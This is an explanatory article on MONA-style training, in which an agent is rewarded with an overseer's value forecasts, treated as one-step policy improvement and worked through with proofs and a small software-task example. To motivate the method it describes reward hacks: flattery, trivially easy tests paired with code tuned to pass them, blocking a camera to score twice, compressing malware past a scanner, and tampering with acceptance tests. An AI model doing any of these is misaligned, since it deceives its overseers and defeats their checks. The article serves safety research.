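# Overseer value forecasts as one-step approximate policy improvement

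## What does it mean to reward an agent with an overseer's forecast?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, by giving it numerical rewards for its actions and adjusting it to collect more of them. Ordinarily the agent learns which early actions lead to reward later by trying them and seeing what follows. An overseer, who may be a person, a team or another AI model, can instead predict how useful each action will be in the long run, without waiting for the outcome. Training then pushes the agent toward the action with the highest prediction and ignores rewards from later steps. AI safety researchers have worked on versions of this idea since about 2014, mainly because it gives the agent little reason to learn plans whose purpose the overseer cannot understand.

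In reinforcement learning terms, an agent rewarded with an overseer's forecast performs one approximate step of policy improvement. It starts from an existing way of doing the task and changes each decision to the one the forecast ranks highest. A small example task makes it easier to learn the terms needed to state this exactly.

### A task with three decisions

Suppose an agent is building software for a client. At Start, it has a first version. It can "deliver now", which ends the task with a reward of 4, or "rework", which gives no immediate reward and leads to a state called Second. At Second, "patch" ends the task with a reward of 3, while "redesign" gives no immediate reward and leads to Third. At Third, "quick finish" ends the task with a reward of 2, and "thorough finish" ends it with a reward of 10.

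The task's states are Start, Second and Third, and its actions are the choices. The immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$. In general, the next state may depend partly on chance, but in the software task the result of each action is certain. Together, the states, actions, rewards and transitions form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

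A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The overseer's usual way of working is also a policy: rework, then patch, and at Third choose a quick finish. This policy never leads to Third, because patching ends the task. But a policy has to cover every state, and the overseer's choice at Third turns out to matter.

Rewards can arrive early or late, so comparing policies requires some decision about how much a late reward counts. That is the job of the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value, and the return from step $t$ onward is the discounted sum

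$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an example to show why discounting gives agents a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the expected length of the interaction is about 20 steps.

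This suggests the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, as a rough measure of how far ahead a discount factor reaches. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, it is also the largest possible return, since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A task with a known end needs no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the number of steps $H$ replaces the effective horizon. The software task is of this kind, with $H = 3$.

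Two functions do most of the work from here on. The state value is the return to expect from a state if one follows a given policy from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right], \quad \text{with actions from } \pi.$$

The action value is the return to expect from taking a particular action first, whether or not the policy would have taken it, and only then following the policy:

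$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. Under the overseer's habit, both are easy to compute from the end of the task backward. A quick finish gives Third a value of 2. Patching gives Second a value of 3. Start is worth 3 as well, because reworking pays nothing and leads to Second. The action values follow.

| State | Action | Reward at once | Value of what follows, under the habit | Q | Q − V |
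|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (V = 3) | deliver now | 4 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Start (V = 3) | rework | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second (V = 3) | patch | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second (V = 3) | redesign | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Third (V = 2) | quick finish | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third (V = 2) | thorough finish | 10 | 0 | 10 | +8 |

Redesigning has an action value of only 2, even though it leads to a state where a reward of 10 is available. This is because $Q^{\pi}$ measures what an action is worth if the overseer's policy $\pi$ takes over afterward, and the overseer finishes quickly at Third. For someone who would finish thoroughly, redesigning at Second is worth 10, and so is reworking at Start.

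The last column is the advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, which measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy. It is zero when the action is the one the policy already takes. In every state, a greedy policy takes the action with the highest action value, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. At Third, the greedy choice is the thorough finish. The $Q$ in that rule can be the exact value in the table or someone's estimate of it, and most of what follows in this subject depends on which one is used.

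### Ordinary and myopic training

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, in each state $s_i$, the action that does best on immediate reward and expected future reward together:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s_{i+1})\right] \Big).$$

The $V^{\pi}$ in this formula belongs to the agent's own policy, which changes during training. In the software task, the agent at first tries actions more or less at random. Eventually it reaches Third, tries the thorough finish and receives 10. As it learns to repeat that choice, the value of Third climbs toward 10. The value of redesigning, which leads to Third, climbs as well, followed by the value of Second. In the end, reworking at Start is worth 10, while delivering now is worth 4. Credit for the reward has moved back two steps from where the agent earned it. The agent can learn this plan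 without anyone foreseeing it, and the overseer with the quick-finish habit may never have considered it.

Myopic optimization cuts that chain. Each action gets credit for its own reward and for nothing later:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\, r(s_i,a).$$

This is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. An agent under this rule delivers the first version for a reward of 4, because reworking gives an immediate reward of 0, and no amount of experience at Third will change its choice at Start. Murphy's overview gives a starker example, a short corridor of cells with a reward of 1 for stepping into the last one. With $\gamma = 0$, every action in the corridor has a value of zero except the final step into the goal, so an agent two cells away has no basis for choosing one action over another.

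Some writers also call the reward-only policy greedy, meaning that it maximizes immediate reward. This can be confusing because a greedy policy in the textbook sense maximizes $Q$, and can be as far-sighted as the $Q$ it uses.

"Myopic" describes how training assigns credit, and an agent trained myopically can still act with foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA* that language models learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. That foresight is a by-product of the text the model learned from. Designers who want foresight about a particular task, and some control over it, have to put it into the reward.

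### Why designers would accept short sight

This method discards the credit from later steps because ordinary reinforcement learning passes it back just as efficiently for strategies nobody wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would reject on understanding it. For example, some chatbots flatter users because users rate flattery highly. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish hacks that fit inside one action, such as flattery, from multi-step reward hacks. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps together, none of which would be enough alone.

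One of their test environments illustrates this. A language model gets a programming problem, writes test cases for it, and then writes code that has to pass those tests. The grader checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. So the model can write correct tests that are much too easy, then write code that handles only the easy cases. The easy tests gain nothing by themselves, and the sloppy code would fail a decent set of tests, but the combination gets full marks. In another environment, the agent moves boxes on a small grid and should push one into a hole. The episode ends as soon as a camera detects a box going in, so the agent can block the camera's view first and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study by an independent researcher, describes such strategies as made of steps that look innocuous individually.

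An obvious way to handle reward hacking is to detect hacks and penalize them. Farquhar and colleagues thought this was the right approach for the systems of early 2025, and they advised against training those systems with their own method. They were worried about stronger agents, such as one that earns money by operating a computer and discovers that emailing ransomware makes money. A scanner on outgoing code catches the malware, so the developers add the scanner's verdict to the reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may then learn to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. An agent that gets credit only for what the overseer expects to be useful has no incentive to learn this, because compressing a file looks no more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone. This holds even if the overseer never thought of compression.

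The drawback is that training on an overseer's forecasts removes good surprises along with bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that strong players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. No human overseer would have forecast its value, so training on human forecasts would probably never have produced it. Ruling out such moves would have no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and an overseer who cannot follow the strategy may be unable to tell which.

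The software task allows both readings. If a thorough finish really does delight the client, ignoring the route to 10 is a waste. But the 10 could instead come from redesigning the product to make it possible to tamper with the client's acceptance test, and then tampering with it. The rewards would be the same and ordinary reinforcement learning would find the route just as reliably, but the designer would much prefer the 4. Short-sighted training looks more attractive the more often one expects to be in the second situation without knowing it.

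### Putting the foresight into the reward

The idea of steering an agent by an overseer's judgment of its actions goes back to a 2014 proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted an alternative to machines that pursue their own goals. An approval-directed agent estimates how its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be fairly mild. Careless ratings would produce a careless agent, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal may end up working against its users and concealing the problem. The agent's decisions also depend on what the overseer can appreciate, which raises the question of whether the agent can ever do better than the overseer.

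Christiano considers an agent about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses, because the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. But if a safe crossing is worth 1, a collapse −1,000 and a detour 0, the expected value of crossing is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1000$, or about −9, and the agent should take the detour. A rating that guides an uncertain agent therefore has to reflect the size of the consequences, which makes it a forecast of value.

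Christiano made this explicit in later writing on reward design. A single decision can have effects decades away, and no agent can learn 40-year dependencies by trial and error. He saw only one real approach, which was to base the reward on the overseer's expectations about long-term consequences. The overseer then has to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be.

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and tested it. They call it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its objective adds one term to the myopic rule:

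$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \Big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward the environment already provides, and $r^A$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of the later reward the action leads to. In the software task, "deliver now" earns an immediate reward of 4 and an approval reward of 0, because nothing follows delivery. "Rework" earns an immediate reward of 0 and an approval reward of 3, because the overseer expects to patch the result. The totals, 4 and 3, are the action values from the table.

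The overseer might instead report how much an action improves on present prospects, which is closer to how Farquhar and colleagues describe approval in words. Subtracting the value of the current state, 3, from both totals leaves the advantages, 1 and 0. The agent's choice stays the same because every action's total in that state falls by the same amount.

Unlike other kinds of feedback, the approval reward must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Christiano was willing to let the overseer look at short-term results first, but Farquhar and colleagues are stricter. They argue from the extreme case. If the overseer let the whole task play out, added up the rewards and returned the sum as approval, the agent would receive exactly the signal that ordinary reinforcement learning uses, including any reward for hacking. The forecast can still take as much work as the designers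 are willing to put in. They could run a prediction market on an action or commission a research project about it, since training need not happen in real time.

Under this restriction, the agent can still exploit the overseer's judgment at the moment of rating. Farquhar and colleagues analyse this with diagrams that show which quantities an action can influence and which of those count toward the agent's objective. Under MONA, training rewards the agent for influencing the immediate result of its action and that step's two rewards, and gives it no reason to influence later states or rewards. Training therefore still rewards the agent for making an action look better than it is, and for any hack that fits in one step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and prints the matching answers. So the designer has to keep each step, which might be one turn of a conversation or one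 request to a website, small enough for the overseer to judge.

The objective also doesn't specify whose future actions the overseer is forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues say the most cautious choice is for overseers to imagine finishing the task themselves, and the numbers in the table are based on this choice. They consider it too restrictive for most purposes, because people can often recognize a good plan that they could not carry out. Their main experiments use forecasts of how useful an action will be if the agent itself carries on. The base policy is the policy that the forecast assumes for the rest of the task, and changing it changes the reward even though the task stays the same. If the overseer comes to believe that the agent would finish thoroughly at Third, the forecast for redesigning rises from 2 to 10. The forecast for reworking also rises from 3 to 10, provided the overseer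 expects the agent to redesign at Second. Reworking then has a higher forecast than delivering now, which is certain to yield 4. If the overseer is wrong about what the agent does at Third, the agent gives up that 4 and ends with 2.

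## Why does maximizing the forecast amount to one step of policy improvement?

Once the overseer has settled whose continuation to forecast, the link to policy improvement takes two lines of algebra. Let $\pi$ be the base policy, and let $\hat V(s')$ be the overseer's forecast of the total future reward from state $s'$ if $\pi$ takes over there. The approval reward for an action is this forecast, averaged over the states the action may lead to and discounted by one step:

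$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big].$$

Adding the immediate reward gives

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big] = \hat Q(s,a).$$

The middle expression is the action value $Q^\pi$ with the forecast in place of the true state value, so the agent's reward is an estimate of $Q^\pi$. A myopic agent that maximizes this reward takes $\arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a)$ in each state, which is the greedy policy with respect to that estimate. The agent needs no value function of its own because the overseer's forecast already accounts for future reward.

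The same construction appears in work unrelated to oversight. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) try to speed up learning on long tasks by giving the agent a heuristic $h$, a prior guess at the long-term value of each state. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 changes the agent's reward to $r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ and its discount factor to $\lambda\gamma$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original task, while $\lambda = 0$ gives exactly the approval-trained agent's problem, with the heuristic as the forecast. Cheng and colleagues point out that the task is then a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, picks one action, receives a payoff and stops. They raise $\lambda$ as the agent gains experience, so the heuristic gradually loses its influence. Farquhar and colleagues note the formal similarity but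 deliberately keep the agent short-sighted.

### Rating improvement instead of total value

In the software task, subtracting the value of the current state from every rating did not change the agent's choice. Adding any amount $b(s)$ that depends only on the current state also leaves the choice unchanged, since $\hat Q(s,a) + b(s)$ and $\hat Q(s,a)$ have the same maximizing actions. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, prove this for policies that randomize too. An overseer can therefore rate how much an action improves matters without knowing what the whole project is worth, and adding 5 to every rating at Start does not affect what the agent chooses there.

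The freedom doesn't extend to the states an action leads to. If the overseer overrates Second by 2, reworking at Start gets 5 against 4 for delivering now. The agent reworks, then patches, and ends with 3 when it could have had 4. Cheng and colleagues show that a forecast can be off by a constant without consequence, but the constant has to be the same for every state, and in a task that ends this includes the finished state. Suppose the overseer adds 2 to the forecast for every unfinished state and correctly puts the future value of finished work at 0. Reworking again beats delivering now, because the overseer has in effect put a bonus on keeping the task going. (Here the bonus happens to pay off, since it also tips the agent toward redesigning at Second and so toward the 10. Nothing guarantees that sort of luck.)

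Most training shifts probability gradually toward better-rated actions instead of jumping straight to the best-rated one. If the strength of the shift is the same for every action, adding a constant to all the ratings still makes no difference. Oren and colleagues show that the constant no longer cancels when the strength differs between actions, as it might if a trainer trusts some ratings more than others. In their example, two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the current policy takes the better one 70 percent of the time. The update puts a weight of 10 on the rating of the worse action and a weight of 1 on the other. With advantages as the ratings, it moves almost all the probability to the better action. With total values, it moves 99.9 percent to the worse one, and the average payoff drops from 1.7 to about 1. Total values and advantages therefore give the same result for a full greedy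 step and for the simplest gradual ones, but a trainer who weights ratings by confidence should ask for advantages.

### The policy improvement theorem

Now suppose that the forecast is exact, so that $\hat Q = Q^\pi$. Let $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be a policy whose choice in every state is at least as good as following $\pi$, provided that $\pi$ handles everything afterward:

$$Q^\pi(s, \pi_{\text{new}}(s)) \ge V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

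The policy improvement theorem, a standard textbook result, is that $V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ for every $s$. In words, if each change is worth making on its own, making all of them at once is too. This isn't obvious, because the forecast for each action assumes that the base policy acts afterward, and under the new policy it doesn't.

The proof postpones the base policy's takeover one step at a time. Start in $s_0$ and let the new policy act:

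$$
\begin{aligned}
V^\pi(s_0) &\le Q^\pi(s_0, \pi_{\text{new}}(s_0)) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma V^\pi(s_1)\big] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma Q^\pi(s_1, \pi_{\text{new}}(s_1))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^\pi(s_2)\big] \\
&\le \dots \le \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big] = V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each inequality applies the condition in the next state, which delays the switch to the base policy by one step. Eventually the task ends, or discounting shrinks the remaining value to zero, so the base policy no longer affects the total.

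The greedy policy always meets the condition, because the best action in a state is worth at least as much as whatever the base policy does there. If the greedy action is strictly better in some state, the greedy policy is strictly better from that state. If no state has a strictly better action, the base policy was already optimal.

The chain of inequalities also shows that, from any state, the agent earns at least the forecast for the action it chose, and it may earn more. For example, suppose patching in the software task earns 1 instead of 3. The forecast for redesigning at Second is still 2, because the overseer would follow it with a quick finish. Since 2 is more than 1, the agent redesigns, reaches Third, finishes thoroughly and earns 10.

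The proof also works if $V^\pi$ is replaced by any forecast that never rates a state above the immediate reward plus the discounted forecast for the next state under the best action there. Cheng and colleagues call such a forecast improvable, and the same unrolling shows that an agent maximizing it earns at least the forecast value. This guarantee can be weak. With non-negative rewards, a forecast of zero everywhere is improvable, but it guarantees only a return of at least zero. The agent is guaranteed to match the overseer's performance only where the forecast is at least as high as the overseer's own value.

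Oren and colleagues call an update "greedification" if the new policy scores at least as high as the old one on whatever estimates the trainer supplies. An approval-trained agent that properly maximizes the forecast achieves this however inaccurate the forecast is. The update counts as policy improvement only if the true return does not fall. Errors in the forecast can make it fall, so the step is only approximately policy improvement.

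### Where the gain comes from

The theorem gives a direction but no amount. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula, now known as the performance difference lemma. For any two policies and any starting state $s_0$,

$$V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{new}},\; a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

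where $A^\pi$ is the advantage over the old policy and $d_{\text{new}}$ is the share of its (discounted) time that the new policy spends in each state. The gain is the effective horizon times the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

The proof is a sum that collapses. On average, the advantage of the action at step $t$ is $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. Adding these up along the new policy's path, with the usual discounting, gives

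$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;-\; V^\pi(s_0),$$

because every $V^\pi$ except the one at the start appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. What remains is the new policy's return minus the old policy's value. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the gain is simply the sum of the advantages over the steps, a version that the lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* leave to the reader as an exercise.

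In the software task, the overseer's habit is worth 3 at Start. The greedy policy delivers now, which has an advantage of +1 and ends the task, so it earns 4. The route through rework, redesign and a thorough finish has advantages of 0, −1 and +8, which sum to 7, so it earns 10.

The formula takes its advantages from the base policy but counts them only at the states the new policy visits. The +8 at Third is by far the largest advantage in the task, but it adds nothing to the greedy policy's return from Start because that policy never reaches Third. Reaching Third would require accepting the −1 at Second, which a greedy step never does, and this limits how much one step can improve on the overseer.

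Kakade and Langford used the same formula to warn that a policy can have little to gain from small changes and still be far from the best policy. When training changes a policy only slightly, the agent keeps visiting roughly the same states, so the gain depends on the advantages there. The distance to the best policy depends on the advantages in the states that the best policy visits, which the current policy may almost never reach. In the software task the habit visits Start and Second, where the largest available advantages are 1 and 0. An overseer who rated actions only in those two states would conclude that almost nothing was left to gain. Kakade and Langford's remedy was to start the agent from a wider spread of states than it would reach by itself.

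### MONA's two guarantees

Farquhar and colleagues use these facts to prove two results about their method. The first concerns an ideal approval reward, equal to the value of the next state under an optimal policy $\pi^*$. An agent that maximizes immediate reward plus this approval is optimal for the original task, because the sum of the rewards is $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ and a policy that is greedy over the optimal action values is itself optimal. The result also follows from the performance difference lemma. No action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy, and the greedy action always has an advantage of zero, so the two policies have the same value.

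They describe this as an existence proof that short-sighted training can solve any task if the feedback is good enough. It isn't a practical method, because an overseer who could supply such forecasts would already know the value of every situation under optimal play. "Optimal" also refers to the reward the environment gives. If the 10 in the software task comes from tampering with the client's acceptance test, the ideal approval leads the agent to tamper. An overseer who scores tampering lower is no longer forecasting measured reward, so the guarantee no longer holds, but preventing such tampering is the reason to have an overseer in that case.

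The other result replaces the optimal policy with an expert who may be far from perfect. If the approval is the value of the next state when the expert acts from there on, immediate reward plus approval is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the expert's policy. The agent chooses the action that maximizes this sum, so by the policy improvement theorem it does at least as well as the expert from every state. Farquhar and colleagues therefore count MONA as one step of improvement. They count imitation, which trains the agent to copy the expert, as zero steps because a perfect imitator only matches the expert. This comparison idealizes both methods by assuming perfect maximization and perfect copying.

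In the software task, with the overseer as the expert, the policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Start | Second | Third | Value from Start, Second, Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation of the overseer's habit | rework | patch | quick finish | 3, 3, 2 |
| Greedy over forecasts that assume the habit | deliver now | patch | thorough finish | 4, 3, 10 |
| Greedy over forecasts that assume the optimal policy | rework | redesign | thorough finish | 10, 10, 10 |

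The greedy policy in the middle row is at least as good as the habit from every state. Its value at Third rises from 2 to 10, but the agent doesn't reconsider redesigning at Second, because the forecast for that action still assumes a quick finish.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of approval, because a purely myopic agent with no approval would also deliver now. If the payment for delivering now drops to 2, the myopic agent still delivers and earns 2. The approval-trained agent compares 2 with the forecast of 3 for reworking, so it reworks, patches and earns 3.

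### What has to hold

Maximizing the forecast amounts to a step of policy improvement only if every forecast assumes the same base policy. An overseer can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose that the overseer, rating actions at Start, imagines a talented colleague who would redesign and finish thoroughly, and so rates reworking at 10. At Second, the overseer imagines doing the job personally, and rates patching at 3 and redesigning at 2. Both sets of forecasts are accurate for the person the overseer has in mind. But the agent reworks, then patches, and ends with 3 after turning down a guaranteed 4. No single policy has these numbers as its action values, so the theorem does not apply. Forecasts that assume the agent itself will carry on, as in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, meet the condition if they all refer to the agent at the same stage of training. The theorem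 then guarantees improvement over the agent as it was when the overseer made the forecasts.

Training must also pass no credit back in time. Heath writes MONA's objective as a discounted sum of approvals over a horizon of $h$ steps, and only $h = 1$ gives the greedy policy. With a longer horizon, the error depends on how the overseer phrases the ratings. If the total ratings from the software task are used in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards along the whole path, delivering now scores 4. Reworking and then patching scores 3 + 3 = 6, although its true reward is 3, because the agent receives the forecast at Start and then the reward that was forecast. The long route to the thorough finish scores 3 + 2 + 10 = 15.

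If the overseer rates improvements instead, the forecasts cancel out. Delivering now scores 1 and the long route scores 0 − 1 + 8 = 7, which are their true returns minus 3, so the agent learns what ordinary reinforcement learning would have taught it without the forecasts. This is called potential-based reward shaping, which Cheng and colleagues discuss as an older way of giving an agent hints without changing which policy is best. The choice between totals and improvements is therefore harmless under myopic optimization, but under ordinary reinforcement learning it determines whether the agent counts the forecasts several times or ends up ignoring them.

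Finally, the agent has to maximize the forecast in every state it reaches. Cheng and colleagues warn that with $\lambda = 0$, an algorithm that only maximizes the reward from the starting state learns what to do in that state but not in later ones. The forecast for a first step covers the whole course of action that follows, so the agent has to be competent at the later steps for it to come true.

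### When the agent only nearly maximizes

Real training never maximizes perfectly. Let $\delta(s)$ be the agent's shortfall in a state, meaning the value of the best action minus the average value of the actions the agent actually takes there. For an exact forecast, the performance difference lemma becomes

$$V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{new}}}\Big[\max_a A^\pi(s,a) - \delta(s)\Big].$$

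The best advantage in a state is never negative, so if the expected advantage of the agent's choice is within $\delta$ of the best in every state, the agent's return can fall below the base policy's by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $H\delta$ in a task of $H$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and a shortfall of 0.05 per step can put the agent up to 5 below the base policy. Imperfect maximization therefore removes the guarantee of improvement even when the overseer's forecasts are exact.

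In the software task, an agent that makes the greedy choice 90% of the time and the other choice 10% of the time earns 3.962 on average, compared with 4 for the exact greedy policy. The loss is small because a non-greedy choice at Start lowers the return by only 1, and an agent that makes another at Second reaches Third, where it can take the good finish.

The average shortfall depends on which states the trainer averages over. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, defines an approximately greedy policy as one whose average shortfall, over some chosen distribution of states, is within a tolerance. Kakade and Langford average over the states the base policy visits, while the formula above averages over the states the new policy visits. An agent can therefore have a small average shortfall on the states the overseer usually visits and still do badly in the states its own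 improvements lead to.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent and the best possible policy is exactly the sum of two parts. At $\lambda = 0$, the first is the agent's shortfall as measured by the overseer's own ratings, averaged over the states the agent visits and multiplied by the effective horizon. A trainer can estimate it without knowing any true values, by comparing the rating of the chosen action with the best available rating, and can usually reduce it with more training. The second part, which they call bias, comes from errors in the forecast and remains even if the agent maximizes the forecast perfectly.

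## How much can an inaccurate forecast cost?

The size of this bias depends on the forecast error, $\varepsilon$, the largest gap between any forecast and the true value it estimates. In the software task, delivering now is worth 4, and reworking is worth 3 if the overseer takes over and patches the result. Suppose the overseer forecasts 3.4 for delivering and 3.6 for reworking, and gets everything else right. Then $\varepsilon = 0.6$, and the agent reworks, patches at Second and ends with 3 instead of 4.

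If the forecasts are off by at most 0.6, the agent can lose at most 1.2 in value on a single decision. Over a long task, this limit grows with the effective horizon because the agent can make the same mistake at every step. Both results have short proofs.

### The cost of one decision

Let $Q$ be the true action values under whichever policy the overseer has in mind, and let $\hat Q$ be the forecasts, so that $|\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state and action. In some state $s$, let $a$ be the action that is really best and $b$ the action with the highest forecast, which is the one the agent takes. Then

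$$Q(s,b) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q(s,a) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The agent chose $b$ over $a$, so the overseer's forecast for $b$ is at least as high as its forecast for $a$. The overseer can have overrated $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrated $a$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the true value of $b$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of $a$.

In the example, the overseer's forecast was 0.6 too low for delivering and 0.6 too high for reworking, the largest errors allowed. Together these errors outweighed the true gap of 1 and put reworking 0.2 ahead. If every forecast had instead been between 0 and 0.6 too high, the forecast for reworking would have been at most 3.6 and the forecast for delivering at least 4, so the agent would still have delivered. In general, one-sided errors limit the loss to $\varepsilon$, because the overseer can't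 both underrate the better action and overrate the worse one.

The same factor of two appears in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), which is about controlling systems subject to random disturbances. The paper also gives conditions under which the loss is zero because the best action is better than the rest by a large enough margin.

### From one decision to a whole task

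Now suppose the overseer is trying to forecast the optimal action values, $Q^*$, and is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Call the agent's policy $\hat\pi$ and let $L(s) = V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)$ be what the agent loses from state $s$ onward, compared with the best possible policy. The loss splits into two parts:

$$L(s) = \big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,b)\big] + \big[Q^*(s,b) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)\big].$$

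Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls them policy mismatch and value propagation. The mismatch is the price of choosing $b$ once and then acting perfectly, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ by the argument above. The propagation part is there because the agent doesn't act perfectly afterward. Both of its terms begin with action $b$, so the immediate rewards cancel and only the discounted loss from the next state remains:

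$$L(s) \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\big].$$

Let $L_{\max}$ be the largest loss from any state. No next state can have a larger one, so $L_{\max} \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma L_{\max}$, and solving for $L_{\max}$ gives

$$L_{\max} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound is the sum $2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon\gamma + 2\varepsilon\gamma^2 + \dots$, which is the discounted total if the agent loses $2\varepsilon$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the agent can lose up to 40. For a task of $H$ steps without discounting, applying the inequality once per step gives a bound of $2H\varepsilon$. For the three-step software task with an error of 0.6, the bound is 3.6, but the agent lost only 1 because it made a mistake only once, at Start.

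Recurring mistakes can add up, as with an agent that answers customers' messages. A careful answer is worth $2\varepsilon$ more in the long run than a hasty one, and neither affects what later messages are worth. The overseer underrates careful answers by $\varepsilon$ and overrates hasty ones by $\varepsilon$, so its forecasts for the two are equal. If the agent always chooses the hasty answer when forecasts tie, it loses $2\varepsilon$ on each message. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it loses 50 over $H = 50$ messages, which is exactly $2H\varepsilon$. Over an endless stream of messages, its discounted loss is exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

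Experience doesn't correct this mistake. The approval reward ignores outcomes, so the error lasts for as long as the overseer holds the same opinion.

A University of Washington course exercise contains a milder version of this problem, in which students construct a task and a forecast for which the greedy policy loses at least $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, half the limit. According to a hint, two states and two actions are enough.

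### Forecasts of states

Under MONA the overseer forecasts only what comes after the immediate reward. Suppose these state values, $\hat V$, are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal ones. In the agent's total reward, $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')]$, the first part is exact and discounting shrinks the error in the second, so the total is within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of $Q^*(s,a)$. Putting $\gamma\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the previous limit gives

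$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The extra $\gamma$ removes the first term of the sum, leaving $2\varepsilon\gamma + 2\varepsilon\gamma^2 + \dots$. In a task of $H$ undiscounted steps, the corresponding bound is $2(H-1)\varepsilon$, because the last action ends the task and leaves no later value to forecast.

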